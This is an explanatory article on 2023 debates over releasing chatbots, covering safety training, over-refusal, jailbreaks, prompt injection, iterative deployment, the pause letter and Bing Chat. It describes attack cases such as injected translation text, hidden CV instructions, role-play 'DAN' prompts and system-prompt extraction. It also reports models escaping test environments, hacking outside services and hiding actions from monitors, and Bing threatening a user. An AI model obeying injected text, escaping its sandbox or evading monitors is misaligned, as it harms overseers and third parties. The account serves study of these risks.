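# Safe and responsible deployment of large language models in 2023, and the role of adversarial prompting

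## How chatbots spread, how they learn to refuse, and what adversarial prompting is

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word. A chatbot lets a person type a request, called a prompt, into a conversation window, and the model writes a reply. OpenAI, a company in San Francisco, released its chatbot ChatGPT to the public for free on 30 November 2022. People used it to write essays, jokes and program code, and some tried to make it write things that OpenAI had trained it to refuse. Through 2023, developers, critics, governments and security researchers disagreed about whether a company should release such a system for mass use while users could still do this, and what precautions it owed the public if it did. Much of the dispute concerned adversarial prompting, the practice of writing input to make a language model break the rules of its developer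 or of the business that deploys it.

### The size of the audience

OpenAI did not expect ChatGPT to attract so many users. According to an account that the programmer Simon Willison (2023) quoted on his blog, many employees, including some in safety roles, did not notice the launch. Others bet on how many people would try the tool in its first week, and nobody guessed more than 100,000. OpenAI's president then announced on Twitter that it had reached a million users within five days.

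Hu (2023), in *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base*, reported for Reuters an estimate by analysts at the Swiss bank UBS that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly active users in January 2023, which would make it the fastest-growing consumer application in history. TikTok took about nine months to reach 100 million, and Instagram two and a half years. ITIF (2023), a Washington think tank, cited a UBS figure of 57 million users by the end of December 2022.

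This was an outside estimate by UBS analysts, based on data from Similarweb, a firm that estimates website traffic and that counted about 13 million unique visitors a day in January. Unique visitors are an imperfect measure of users, because some people open the page and leave, and one person with a phone and a laptop may well be counted twice. Wodecki (2023), in *ChatGPT May Be Fastest Growing App of All Time, UBS Says*, reported the bank's figure as 123 million and called it "unique visitors" in one line and "active users" in another. Lloyd Walmsley, one of the UBS analysts, acknowledged in Engadget's *ChatGPT reportedly reached 100 million users in January* that part of the traffic might be "people just coming to look".

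The New York Times reported a much lower figure of more than 30 million users two months after the launch, with roughly five million visits a day, citing two people with knowledge of the numbers. Willison (2023) thought this far more reliable because Similarweb bases its estimates on information from some browser extensions. The daily figures also conflict. One person can visit several times in a day, so visits should outnumber visitors, but five million visits is far fewer than 13 million visitors. At least one source was badly wrong, and the insiders, though anonymous, were better placed than a bank to know the real figures.

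The difference matters less to the safety dispute than it might seem, because even thirty million people in two months is more testers than any company could hire, and OpenAI had no way of choosing them. OpenAI gave its own count later, at its developer conference in October 2025, where chief executive Sam Altman put the 2023 figure at 100 million weekly users (Willison, 2025, *OpenAI DevDay 2025 live blog*). *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (Mediasat, 2026) reports more than 1.2 billion weekly users by December 2026, about twelve times the 2023 figure.

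### How a developer makes a chatbot

According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, the safety document that came out with the company's GPT-4 model in March 2023, training often has two stages. The first uses a very large collection of text from the internet. The program reads a stretch of text, assigns a probability to every possible next word (strictly, to every next token, which may be only part of a word), and then compares its prediction with the word that really follows. An optimisation procedure adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that the real word would have received a higher probability. For a text of words w₁, w₂, …, w_T, the procedure lowers the quantity

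L = −Σ log p(w_t | w₁, …, w_{t−1}),

where p is the probability the model gave to the word that came next. With natural logarithms, a word that the model gave a probability of one half adds about 0.7 to the sum, and a word it gave one chance in a hundred adds about 4.6. Surprises are expensive, and lowering L across a huge body of text forces the model to pick up grammar, facts, styles of argument and a good deal of chemistry.

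After this stage, the model can continue text but does not reliably answer questions. On the internet, one question often follows another, so a model with only this training may respond to a question with another question. The outside experts OpenAI recruited to probe GPT-4 found the raw model hard to work with, so the company based its analysis on versions with further training.

In this second stage of training, people rate the model's answers to sample prompts, a separate program learns to predict their ratings, and the optimisation procedure adjusts the language model towards answers with high predicted ratings. This is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), or safety training when the purpose is to teach a model to refuse certain requests. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes an additional automatic grader, which was GPT-4 itself with a written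 marking scheme. It sorted each answer into one of several classes, such as a refusal in the style OpenAI wanted, an evasive or rambling refusal, forbidden content, or a safe answer. OpenAI rewarded the model for refusing prompts that asked for something harmful and for answering prompts that the company knew to be harmless.

Whoever deploys a model trained this way usually writes a system prompt, a set of instructions placed before the user's conversation. A furniture shop might instruct the model to answer only questions about the shop's furniture, be brief, and not discuss competitors. The user normally does not see these instructions. The model receives both the system prompt and the user's words as text, and it gives the system prompt more weight because it was trained to.

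Developers can add safety classifiers, separate models that check requests or answers and block those they classify as harmful. Classifiers can also be used for monitoring. OpenAI trained a range of them for GPT-4 and used them to help find customers who broke its usage policies. Classifiers also learn from examples and can pick up unintended patterns. In the GPT-4 system card, OpenAI acknowledged that a biased classifier could allow a harmless love story about a heterosexual couple but flag one with queer characters.

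All these outer layers work only if the developer runs the model on its own computers. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, run it without the system prompt and classifiers, and retrain it to undo the safety training.

### Why a refusal is a tendency and not a rule

A chatbot refuses a request the same way it answers one, by computing which words are likely to come next. Safety training has made an apology and a polite "no" the likely continuation of prompts such as a request for bomb-making instructions. The model has no built-in check like those that enforce rules in ordinary software. A cash machine, for example, compares the sum a customer asks for with the daily limit, and rephrasing the request would not change the result.

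A chatbot trained to refuse harmful requests may still answer some of them. Chatbots usually choose among probable words with some randomness, so the same prompt can produce different replies, and OpenAI warned of this alongside the sample answers it published. Training can also reward refusal only on the examples it includes. How the chatbot handles other requests depends on how well that training carries over to wordings, languages and situations missing from the examples.

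Models that learn to refuse harmful requests can also refuse or block harmless ones, which is called over-refusal. When OpenAI asked an early version of GPT-4 where to find cheap cigarettes, it replied that it did not provide information on obtaining illegal or harmful products. A later version expressed disapproval of smoking and then listed places to buy cigarettes, such as tobacco shops and duty-free counters. OpenAI wrote that models trained on human feedback could still handle unsafe inputs unreliably while becoming too cautious on safe ones, and that vague instructions to the human raters could cause both problems. Developers who make a model refuse more often to prevent harmful answers should expect to lose some useful answers as well.

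There is also little sign that the second stage removes what the model learned in the first. On the multiple-choice exams that OpenAI tried, the raw GPT-4 and the version with human-feedback training did equally well on average. The exams covered subjects such as law and biology, not weapons, so the result is only suggestive. Still, it is consistent with the idea that safety training changes what a model does with its knowledge but leaves most of that knowledge in place. OpenAI said its measures made bad behaviour harder to elicit, "but doing so is still possible", and that developers therefore also needed to monitor for abuse and keep improving the model after release.

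### Who attacks whom

Adversarial prompting comes in two kinds, which differ most clearly in who the attacker is and who could be harmed.

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce what its safeguards are meant to prevent. The user is attacking the developer's rules. Suppose a company has trained its chatbot never to swear. A user asks for a scene from a play in which a sailor hits his thumb with a hammer, and the chatbot writes lines in which the sailor swears. The user got what they wanted, so if anyone is worse off, it is the company or, when the output is more dangerous than swearing, whoever the user harms with it.

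Prompt injection is text that overrides the instructions an application's builder gave the model. The data scientist Riley Goodside demonstrated it in September 2022 on GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model that businesses could already rent and build into their own software. He instructed the model to translate a piece of text from English into French. The text was itself an instruction to drop the task and print a joke phrase instead, and GPT-3 printed the phrase. The Decoder, a technology news site, noted that this required no programming knowledge.

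Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, explained why prompt injection worked. The application joins the builder's instruction and the outsider's text into a single string, and the model has no dependable way to tell where one ends and the other begins. He took the name from SQL injection, an old attack in which somebody types a database command into a field meant for data, such as a username. (A Twitter user had used the same name in May 2022, but Willison's post spread it.) Database programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data separately. Willison hoped for something similar in language models, but in April 2023 he added a note to the post saying that this looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, with the current architecture.

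In the translation example, the user supplies the hostile text and the application's owner suffers the harm. This happened publicly on 15 September 2022, when a recruitment start-up released a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to answer any post about remote work. Twitter users soon got it to repeat nonsense, threaten to overthrow the president and reveal its instructions, which were to respond with a positive attitude towards remote work.

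Prompt injection is indirect when the attacker's instructions are in a web page, email or file that the model reads during a task. For example, a recruiter might use a chatbot to rank job applications, and an applicant might add a line to his CV, in white text on a white page, asking for a top mark. The recruiter cannot see the line, but the model receives it with the rest of the document and may act on it. The victim in this case is the user, who has broken none of the developer's rules.

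Jailbreaking and prompt injection can cause different kinds of harm. A jailbroken chatbot gives text to the person who asked for it, while an injected prompt can cause an application with access to somebody's mailbox to take actions in it. RedMonk, a software analyst firm, introduced an interview with Willison by saying that people often confuse moderation, which keeps a model from saying bad things, with security, which keeps an attacker from making it leak private data or trigger tools.

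Many sources blur the distinction between prompt injection and jailbreaking. Willison (2024) complained in March of that year that he kept seeing people write "prompt injection" when they meant jailbreaking. By his test, which maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces, an attack is prompt injection only if it involves a trusted string joined to an untrusted one. Sander Schulhoff (2024), in *Prompt Injection VS Jailbreaking*, admitted that he had treated jailbreaking as a subset of prompt injection until a conversation on X changed his mind. The security vendor Pillar Security points out that the OWASP Top 10 for language models (2025 edition) and MITRE ATLAS, two reference lists that companies use to classify attacks, both file jailbreaking under prompt injection. This grouping makes some sense because both attacks use crafted input, and a single piece of text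 can carry out both. But a product sold as protection against "prompt injection" may have been built to stop only one of them, and a good result against jailbreaks is no evidence that an email assistant is safe.

Researchers who measure an attack usually report an attack success rate, which can be either the share of attempts that obtain a forbidden answer or the share of harmful requests for which at least one attempt does. If researchers try each of 100 harmful requests ten times, and exactly one attempt per request succeeds, the rate is 10 per cent by the first definition and 100 per cent by the second. A universal jailbreak is a single technique that unblocks a whole class of forbidden behaviour, so whoever has it need not start afresh with every question. Red teaming, a term also used in the military and computer security, is an organised attempt to find such weaknesses before others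 do.

### From Twitter threads to government documents

In September 2022 adversarial prompting was a matter for a few programmers on social media. Fifteen months later it was in legislation.

- **11–12 September 2022:** Goodside posts his translation examples on Twitter and Willison gives the attack its lasting name.
- **22 September 2022:** the company Preamble publishes Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022), revealing that it had privately reported the flaw on 3 May.
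- **30 November 2022:** OpenAI opens ChatGPT to the public.
- **December 2022:** users of the forum Reddit begin to trade "DAN" prompts, which ask ChatGPT to play a character without rules.
- **February 2023:** a Stanford student gets Microsoft's new Bing Chat to disclose its hidden instructions.
- **February 2023:** Kai Greshake and colleagues describe indirect prompt injection in a research paper.
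- **14 March 2023:** OpenAI announces GPT-4 after six months of work that, in the announcement Willison quotes, drew on adversarial testing, and it discusses jailbreaks in the system card.
- **July 2023:** researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and partner institutions publish an automatic method for producing jailbreaks.
- **August 2023:** visitors to DEF CON, a hackers' convention in Las Vegas, attack several companies' chatbots in a public exercise that the White House supports.
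- **August 2023:** Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warns that prompt injection may be inherent in the technology.
- **30 October 2023:** President Biden signs an executive order under which developers of the most powerful models must give the government their red-teaming results.
- **8–9 December 2023:** negotiators for the European Union agree on the AI Act, with a duty of adversarial testing for the most capable general-purpose models.

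By the end of that period the participants had settled into four broad positions. OpenAI and other developers argued for *release and repair*, which they called iterative deployment. They would release a system in stages and correct it based on how people used it. Others wanted the companies to *slow down*, arguing that chatbots had gone into mass use before anyone could vouch for them. Some security researchers gave narrower advice to businesses that build on language models, *do not build on it yet*. Willison had come close to this view within days of naming prompt injection, when he wrote in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* (2022) that he wanted to be confident he could secure such software before he committed to shipping it. Sceptics held that *the danger is overstated*. They asked about marginal risk, the harm a model makes possible beyond what search engines, other models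 and existing tools already allow, and suspected that for most jailbreaks it was close to nothing. One person could hold more than one of these views, since someone who doesn't mind a chatbot writing a rude poem may still not want it reading their email.

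## The developers' case for releasing early and repairing in use

OpenAI began renting out language models in June 2020, two and a half years before ChatGPT, when it gave developers and researchers access to GPT-3 through an API. The API let their programs send text to a model on OpenAI's computers and receive its reply. According to OpenAI's *Language model safety and misuse*, two years of this showed that customers often misused the models in ways other than those the company had feared most, and that existing tests had limitations. OpenAI wrote that it could not have learned this without real users.

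Iterative deployment is based on that experience. OpenAI's *Our approach to AI safety* (2023) explained the policy to the general public on 5 April 2023. SiliconANGLE's *Amid ‘hallucinations,’ OpenAI details how it’s striving to improve the accuracy* (2023) noted that President Biden had called on AI developers to take responsibility for the safety of their products just hours earlier.

### Why release a system that nobody can fully test

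Developers argue that testing before release cannot find every problem. OpenAI tests a model before release and pays outsiders to attack it, but testers only try what occurs to them. Millions of users bring other motives, trades and languages, and some will spend days trying to make a chatbot misbehave. OpenAI conceded that it could not predict all the good uses or abuses of its technology, and concluded that learning from use had to be part of making it safe.

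A developer must also be able to act on what it learns. OpenAI offers its most capable models through its own services and its API, so it can watch for misuse, close an account, retrain the model or withdraw it. Changes to a hosted model reach nearly all users at once. Developers using the API could keep the March 2023 version of GPT-4 only until 14 June, according to OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-4*. None of these controls works for open-weight models, and even a hosted model's developer cannot recall an answer that a user has already copied.

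The rest of the case concerns society at large. Sam Altman made it in February 2023 in OpenAI's essay *Planning for AGI and beyond*, which is about artificial general intelligence (AI systems generally smarter than humans). He thought a gradual transition would be better than a sudden one because people could try the systems for themselves and governments could write rules "while the stakes are relatively low". He wanted to avoid having only one chance to get things right. He added that most expert predictions about AI had been wrong so far, which made it very difficult to plan without real-world experience.

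OpenAI compared early release with the later release of a stronger model, rather than with no release at all. The later release would reach a public that had never used a language model and regulators with no experience of one. The argument is that if some mistakes are unavoidable, they will do less harm with a weaker model.

The argument depends on progress being continuous, so that lessons from the current system carry over to the next, a premise OpenAI made explicit in its later statement *How we think about safety and alignment*. If a new model acquired a dangerous ability abruptly, experience with its predecessor would be a poor guide. The company contrasted this view of progress with its earlier handling of GPT-2, which it at first withheld for fear of malicious use. Altman wrote that OpenAI would "significantly change our plans around continuous deployment" if the balance of benefits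 and dangers shifted. He named possible causes, such as help for malicious actors and an unsafe race between developers, but did not set a threshold.

### Anthropic's narrower version

Anthropic, a rival company whose founding team had led the training of GPT-3, also believed that safety research needs contact with real systems, but at first it did not offer its models to the public. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) argued that some safety methods work only on large models and that the most serious problems may appear only in systems close to human ability. On this argument, a safety-minded organisation needs such models but does not necessarily have to offer them to millions of people. Anthropic trained the first version of its chatbot Claude in the spring of 2022, kept it for research, and began to deploy it once the gap between Claude and the best public systems had narrowed.

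So a company could learn something from a frontier model without a mass launch, though presumably not what OpenAI was learning from ChatGPT's users that winter. Anthropic's restraint also had a limited effect on public safety after November 2022, because anyone who wanted a chatbot could get one from OpenAI.

Anthropic wrote that the most pessimistic scenarios might look like optimistic ones until very powerful systems exist, which would make experience with earlier systems an unreliable guide. A sufficiently capable model with bad aims could behave well in every test and early release, giving its developer years of reassuring data. Anthropic therefore planned to commit publicly to developing models beyond a given level of capability only if it could meet safety standards. These commitments became its Responsible Scaling Policy, which Amodei (2023) described that November in *Dario Amodei’s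 prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit*.

### Seven months with GPT-4

GPT-4 is the best-documented example of OpenAI's approach in 2023. The model finished training in August 2022 and was released on 14 March 2023. ChatGPT opened about halfway through this period, so for the last three and a half months, members of the public were attacking GPT-4's predecessor while OpenAI prepared GPT-4.

The system card compares GPT-4-early, which was trained to follow instructions but had few safety measures, with GPT-4-launch, the version for sale, which was trained further to be helpful and harmless. More than 50 outside experts, in fields including chemistry and education, tested early versions of the model and later ones with some safety measures. OpenAI used their findings to decide what to fix. For instance, it collected extra training data on requests about dangerous chemicals. The Alignment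 Research Center, a non-profit research group, tested whether the model could copy itself and gather resources without human help, and concluded that it probably could not yet. OpenAI ran an internal adversarial test of GPT-4-launch on 10 March, four days before the release.

GPT-4-early would help users plan attacks and find websites that sold illegal goods. GPT-4-launch refused many such requests, and OpenAI published pairs of answers to show the difference. OpenAI acknowledged that it had picked the examples by hand, so they illustrate the kind of change but not how often it occurred.

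OpenAI also wrote that, by drawing on data from the use of previous models, it had "reduced the surface area of adversarial prompting or exploits", meaning the range of inputs that could get round the safeguards. This is the central promise of iterative deployment, but OpenAI did not quantify the reduction. It did report a figure for false statements. OpenAI collected ChatGPT answers that users had flagged as untrue and used them in training, and GPT-4-launch scored 19 percentage points higher than the latest GPT-3.5 model at avoiding false claims about the world. GPT-3.5 was a weaker model in most respects, so users' reports cannot account for all of the improvement.

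### How GPT-4 learned which requests to refuse

OpenAI filtered some erotic text out of the data for GPT-4's first stage of training. For the second stage, it had contractors write sample answers, which GPT-4 learned to imitate. The contractors also ranked alternative answers for the human-feedback training, and a program called a reward model learned to predict their rankings. OpenAI found the resulting model safer but still "quite brittle", as it gave some unsafe answers and refused some requests it should have answered.

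To correct this, the company added its automatic graders, which it called rule-based reward models. These were copies of GPT-4 with written marking schemes.

1. OpenAI gathers prompts. Most come from people using its products, with their consent, and others from red teamers, existing datasets and language models. Automatic tools and human reviewers sort them by content, so that the company knows which ones ask for something harmful.
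2. The version of GPT-4 in training answers a prompt.
3. The grading copy receives the answer, a set of rules in multiple-choice form and, optionally, the prompt. One set of rules in the card has eighteen options. They distinguish a bare apology from a refusal that gives reasons, and both from various kinds of harmful content.
4. The grader chooses an option, and the training software converts the choice into a reward. A refusal earns a reward if the request was harmful, and an answer earns one if the request was harmless.
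5. The software combines this reward with the score from the reward model that learned from human rankings, and adjusts GPT-4 accordingly.

The last step needs care because the two scores can conflict. In the simplest form, the total reward for an answer is

R = r_human + w · r_rule,

where w is the weight of the written rules. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the human-trained model gives a fluent harmful answer 2 points and a curt refusal 0.5, while the rules give them −1 and +1. If w is 0.5, the harmful answer wins by 1.5 to 1. The refusal wins only when w exceeds 0.75. If w is too high, however, the rules drown out everything else the human raters cared about, such as whether the answer is any use. OpenAI calculated weights to overcome the unwanted preferences and rewrote some of the conflicting ranking data.

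It also trained the model on pairs of similar requests. A language model rewrote a forbidden prompt into a harmless one that was as close as possible to the original, and the grader checked that GPT-4 did not refuse it. A question about breaking into a neighbour's shed might become one about protecting a shed from burglars. Without such pairs, a model can learn to refuse any prompt that contains the word "burglar".

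To counter jailbreaks, OpenAI asked contractors to try to get round GPT-4's refusals and trained the model on their rankings of the results. The company reported that this made GPT-4 more robust but did not fully solve the problem. One inherent weakness of the method is that if GPT-4 misinterprets a strangely worded request, the copy of GPT-4 that marks its answer may well do the same. OpenAI also designed and tested most of its measures in English, from an American point of view.

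Users later found gaps that the team had missed. Shane Jones, a software engineer, publicly pointed out that GPT-4 sometimes forwarded image requests written in Morse code that it refused in plain English. OpenAI thanked him in a revised version of the card. Iterative deployment should work this way, but here it relied on an outsider choosing to report the flaw rather than exploit it.

### Watching the customers

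OpenAI also monitored use because it did not expect training to be enough. The card's abstract describes the company's measures as limited and "brittle in some cases". Classifiers flagged suspicious content, and human reviewers checked whether the classifiers were right. OpenAI could warn, suspend or, in severe cases, ban a user who repeatedly asked for forbidden material. Staff also investigated unusual API traffic to learn about new kinds of abuse.

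Monitoring was most useful against jailbreaks that used system messages, OpenAI's name for system prompts. In the launch announcement, OpenAI openly told customers that these were the easiest way to jailbreak the model. At that time developers could write system messages but ordinary ChatGPT users could not, so anyone who used them for a jailbreak was a customer whose account OpenAI could close. But a ban comes only after the misuse, and a banned customer can try to open another account.

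### What "82% less likely" measures

To summarize GPT-4's safety, OpenAI reported that the model was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for disallowed content. OpenAI specified on its GPT-4 product page that this was "on our internal evaluations", but left out that qualification in the April post.

The figure is relative. If GPT-3.5 had answered 40 of 100 forbidden requests, GPT-4 would have answered about seven. OpenAI wrote the test prompts to be challenging, so the share for everyday requests may have been quite different. OpenAI also reported that GPT-4 followed company policy 29% more often than GPT-3.5 on sensitive requests, such as those about medical advice or self-harm. GPT-4 produced toxic text 0.73% of the time, against 6.48% for GPT-3.5, on a public collection of sentence openings that tend to draw offensive continuations.

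None of these figures measures what happens when somebody keeps trying. Take the seven-in-a-hundred model and assume, for simplicity, that every attempt at every request has the same independent chance p of success. The chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With p at 7.2%, the chance that at least one of 20 attempts succeeds is about 78%. For the older model, with p at 40%, success is almost certain. The 82% improvement against someone who asks once therefore shrinks to about 22% against someone who asks 20 times. These figures assume that attempts are independent, which real attempts are not. The model may refuse some requests no matter how often a person asks, which would make it safer than this estimate, but attackers also learn from each failure and can copy jailbreaks that others post on Reddit.

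The figure also doesn't account for needless refusals, so a model that refused every request, even harmless ones, would score 100%. It counts all harmful answers equally, however detailed they are. OpenAI had found that GPT-4 without safeguards could give more detailed guidance on illegal activities than earlier models, so some of the harmful answers that remained may have been worse than those from earlier models.

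OpenAI later reported such results in more detail in its 2025 *GPT-4.5 System Card*, which gave separate scores for ordinary and difficult prompts. GPT-4.5 avoided unsafe answers in 99% of cases on the standard test and 85% on the challenging one. On the standard test, it avoided over-refusal in only 71% of the relevant cases, no better than the older GPT-4o. The single figure from 2023 did not show this trade-off between avoiding unsafe answers and avoiding over-refusal.

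### Users as testers

An obvious objection to iterative deployment is that it uses the public as unpaid testers of a commercial product. Many of GPT-4's early testers were in fact paying to use it. The model was at first available only to ChatGPT's paying subscribers and through the API, where developers paid three cents per thousand tokens of prompt and six cents per thousand tokens of reply. OpenAI had users' consent to train on their prompts, but people whom a user harasses or defrauds with the model's help have not consented to anything.

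The policy is also very convenient for the developers. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory* remarked that learning from systems in use fit well with OpenAI's commercial strategy. In *Anthropic*, his notes on that company's Core Views essay, Matuschak similarly complained that the essay never discussed the enormous incentives to speed up that the company's founders, funders and employees would all face.

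Some of the evidence comes from OpenAI, which recruited forecasters with good records in prediction contests and asked them how the details of GPT-4's launch might affect the race between developers. They predicted that delaying the launch another six months and publicizing it more quietly would each make the race accelerate less. OpenAI said it had waited as long as it did partly because it was worried about a race, but it did not wait the additional six months.

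The developers reply that a profitable policy can still be the right one. OpenAI held GPT-4 back for more than six months, which cost it sales. Altman pointed to a cap on investors' returns and to the non-profit that governed the company and could overrule its commercial interests. In April OpenAI added that future systems might need longer before release, and asked for effective governance worldwide "so no one cuts corners to get ahead". That request is sensible, but by making it OpenAI concedes that a company facing competition cannot rely on its own restraint.

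The reply is convincing about the need for some real-world use but much less convincing about the scale. If an abuse turns up once in a million conversations, a pilot with 10,000 users who hold ten conversations each has only about a 10% chance of revealing it, so OpenAI is right that finding rare abuses takes a large number of users. But the same pilot would almost certainly reveal a fault that turns up once in a thousand conversations, and the developer could repair it before anyone outside the pilot encountered it. OpenAI's stated policy was to release to "a steadily broadening group of people", but ChatGPT had opened to the whole public on a single day.

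### The pauses of 2026

Altman's promise to change plans if the dangers grew went largely untested until the summer of 2026. In July, during OpenAI's own testing, its models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Iterative deployment assumes that a model is safe in the laboratory, where its developer can learn too little, and that harm occurs in the outside world. These models harmed outsiders during laboratory testing, before any release.

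OpenAI immediately paused certain runs of its frontier models in its research clusters, and later wrote that the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". On 18 August it announced that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy, and that its largest planned run remained on hold. In the statement, quoted at length in Constellation Research's *OpenAI: We'll hit pause on model reinforcement learning for safety*, the company acknowledged that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow with their capabilities. Competitive pressure remained, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) quoted chief scientist Jakub Pachocki on the "incredible feeling of urgency" to advance and to prepare for similar development elsewhere.

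The next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, followed on 3 September. Horne (2026) reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* that it was the first OpenAI model to reach the company's "Critical" level of cybersecurity risk. OpenAI staged the release, starting with a limited set of organisations and planning to reach paying ChatGPT users within about a week, which is little time to learn from one group before admitting the next.

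However, OpenAI did use the July incident to build a new test, according to its *GPT-6 Astra*. The test gives a model a difficult or impossible task and measures whether it goes beyond its permitted targets. The older GPT-5.6 Sol, tested without the safeguards it has in commercial use, did so in 48% of cases, and Astra did so in none. This is by far the clearest measured example of repair after failure in OpenAI's record, but the test is the company's own and is modelled on an incident it already knew about.

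Later in September a research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI halted training of its most capable models again, this time for 11 days, and resumed on 1 October with internet access blocked, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and reached the live internet, and OpenAI closed the routes they had used.

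METR and Redwood Research, which evaluate AI safety, had found a flaw in a pilot review earlier in the year that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that OpenAI had told both groups it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but that neither had verified the fixes. By then the company had informed more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents.

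In November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a cheaper model, GPT-6.2 Sol, to subscribers and developers. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reported that both had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity and the High level in biology and chemistry, and that OpenAI had expanded its monitoring and tightened its filters for dangerous requests.

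## The case that chatbots were released too fast

Two groups argued in 2023 that AI companies were moving too fast, but neither found the other's reasons convincing. One group feared what the next generation of models might do, while the other objected to what companies were already doing with the current one. They published their statements three days apart at the end of March, and the second was largely an attack on the first.

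### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* is an open letter dated 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI announced GPT-4. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It said the pause should be public and verifiable and include every important developer, and that governments should impose a moratorium if the laboratories could not arrange the pause quickly.

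Institute staff wrote the letter after consulting the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, among others. It has gathered 31,810 signatures, including Elon Musk's. Some early signatures were false because somebody shared the text online before the institute was ready, and people added others' names without their consent.

The signatories described the laboratories as locked in "an out-of-control race" to build systems that nobody could understand, predict or reliably control. In its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause on Giant AI* (2023), the Future of Life Institute added that the companies would probably like a pause too but felt competitive pressure to continue. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose, with invented scores, that two laboratories get 3 points each if both pause and 1 each if both race, while a laboratory that races alone gets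 4 and one that pauses alone gets 0. Each laboratory scores one point more by racing, whatever its rival does. Both race and end up with 1 point, although both would prefer 3. One company cannot solve this alone, so the institute asked for a pause that covered everybody and that outsiders could check.

OpenAI counted on learning from release, but the letter's signatories wanted developers to build powerful systems only once they were confident that the effects would be good and the risks manageable. They also wanted shared protocols that made the systems safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". They quoted Altman's February essay, which said that independent review before training might become important at some point, and replied, "That point is now."

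However, the institute asked for a halt to training, and its FAQ exempted systems already on the market, so ChatGPT, Bing Chat and GPT-4 would all have stayed available. The demand was more compatible with iterative deployment than the dispute suggests, because OpenAI could have spent the six months learning from GPT-4's users and applied the lessons to its successor.

Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher at Hugging Face, also complained in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that it was unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4. The institute suggested measuring a model's power by the total computation used to train it, but OpenAI had not published that figure for GPT-4.

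### The reply from the "Stochastic Parrots" authors

The letter's first footnote cites "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper by Mitchell, Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and Angelina McMillan-Major, as evidence that AI poses profound risks. The four replied on 31 March through the DAIR Institute (2023), a research organisation that Gebru founded. They pointed out that their paper had already proposed some of the letter's recommendations, but argued that hype and fearmongering overshadowed those recommendations.

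They first objected that the letter directed attention to imagined "powerful digital minds" and away from what was already happening: companies were exploiting workers and taking data on a massive scale to build their products, synthetic text and images were flooding public life, and power was concentrating in a few hands. They attributed the letter's priorities to longtermism, the view that present moral decisions should give great weight to the far future.

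Their second objection was to talk of minds that might outsmart us. They argued that it exaggerates what the systems can do, encourages people to trust the output, and shifts responsibility from the company to the product. If a chatbot gives dangerous advice, they wanted people to ask who built it and who put it on sale, not what it intended. They called for laws that would make companies disclose their training data and model designs, label synthetic media, and take responsibility for what their products produce. They also wanted the people most affected to have a say, including artists whose work companies had used and workers traumatised by filtering the systems' output.

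The two sides agreed on more than their tone suggests. Both wanted new regulation, as well as watermarks and other ways to trace synthetic media. Both also held developers responsible for harm, which the institute called "liability for AI-caused harm". Neither side trusted the companies to set the pace. The critics quoted with approval the letter's line that decisions about AI should not fall to unelected technology leaders, though they did not want to leave them to computer scientists either.

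The letter and its critics disagreed about whether the race had to be accepted and managed or could be rejected. The letter called for giving society time to adapt. The critics replied that nobody had to adapt to the priorities of a few companies, and that the profit motive was driving the race. A pause alone would have left that motive in place, along with every practice the critics had listed.

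The institute replied in its FAQ that it also cared about present harms and, correctly, that the two concerns were compatible. The letter's longer list of policies covered several of those harms, but its headline demand did nothing about existing products. The critics dismissed the risk from future systems without giving much argument that it was small. OpenAI's models broke into outside companies' computers during testing in July 2026, so calling the danger "imaginary" now seems wrong, though it did not require a digital mind.

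### Ten days of Bing Chat

In February 2023, Microsoft provided an example of haste having consequences, so the argument did not depend on future models. On 7 February, it opened a limited preview of a new version of its Bing search engine with a built-in chatbot. The chatbot ran on an early version of GPT-4, so members of the public were using that model five weeks before OpenAI announced it. O'Brien, who covered the launch for the Associated Press, wrote in *Is Bing too belligerent?* that Microsoft was racing the technology to consumers ahead of Google.

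The first problem came the next day, when Kevin Liu, a Stanford student, used prompt injection to make the chatbot reveal its hidden instructions and its codename, Sydney, according to the OECD's *Bing Chatbot Exposes Confidential Instructions After Prompt Injection Attack* (2023). One of the instructions was not to disclose that name. Marvin von Hagen, another user, repeated the result on 9 February. Microsoft confirmed that the instructions were genuine, and its director of communications called them "part of an evolving list of controls" in a statement quoted by BGR.

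Over the following week, users posted conversations that had gone wrong in stranger ways. When one user asked about showings of *Avatar 2*, the chatbot kept replying that it was still 2022. Others received insults about their looks or comparisons to Hitler. When von Hagen asked what it thought of him, the chatbot searched the web, found his post about the instructions, and produced a reply that called him a threat and ranked the chatbot's rules above not harming him. Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, talked with it for two hours, and it generated declarations of love for him and statements that he did not love his wife.

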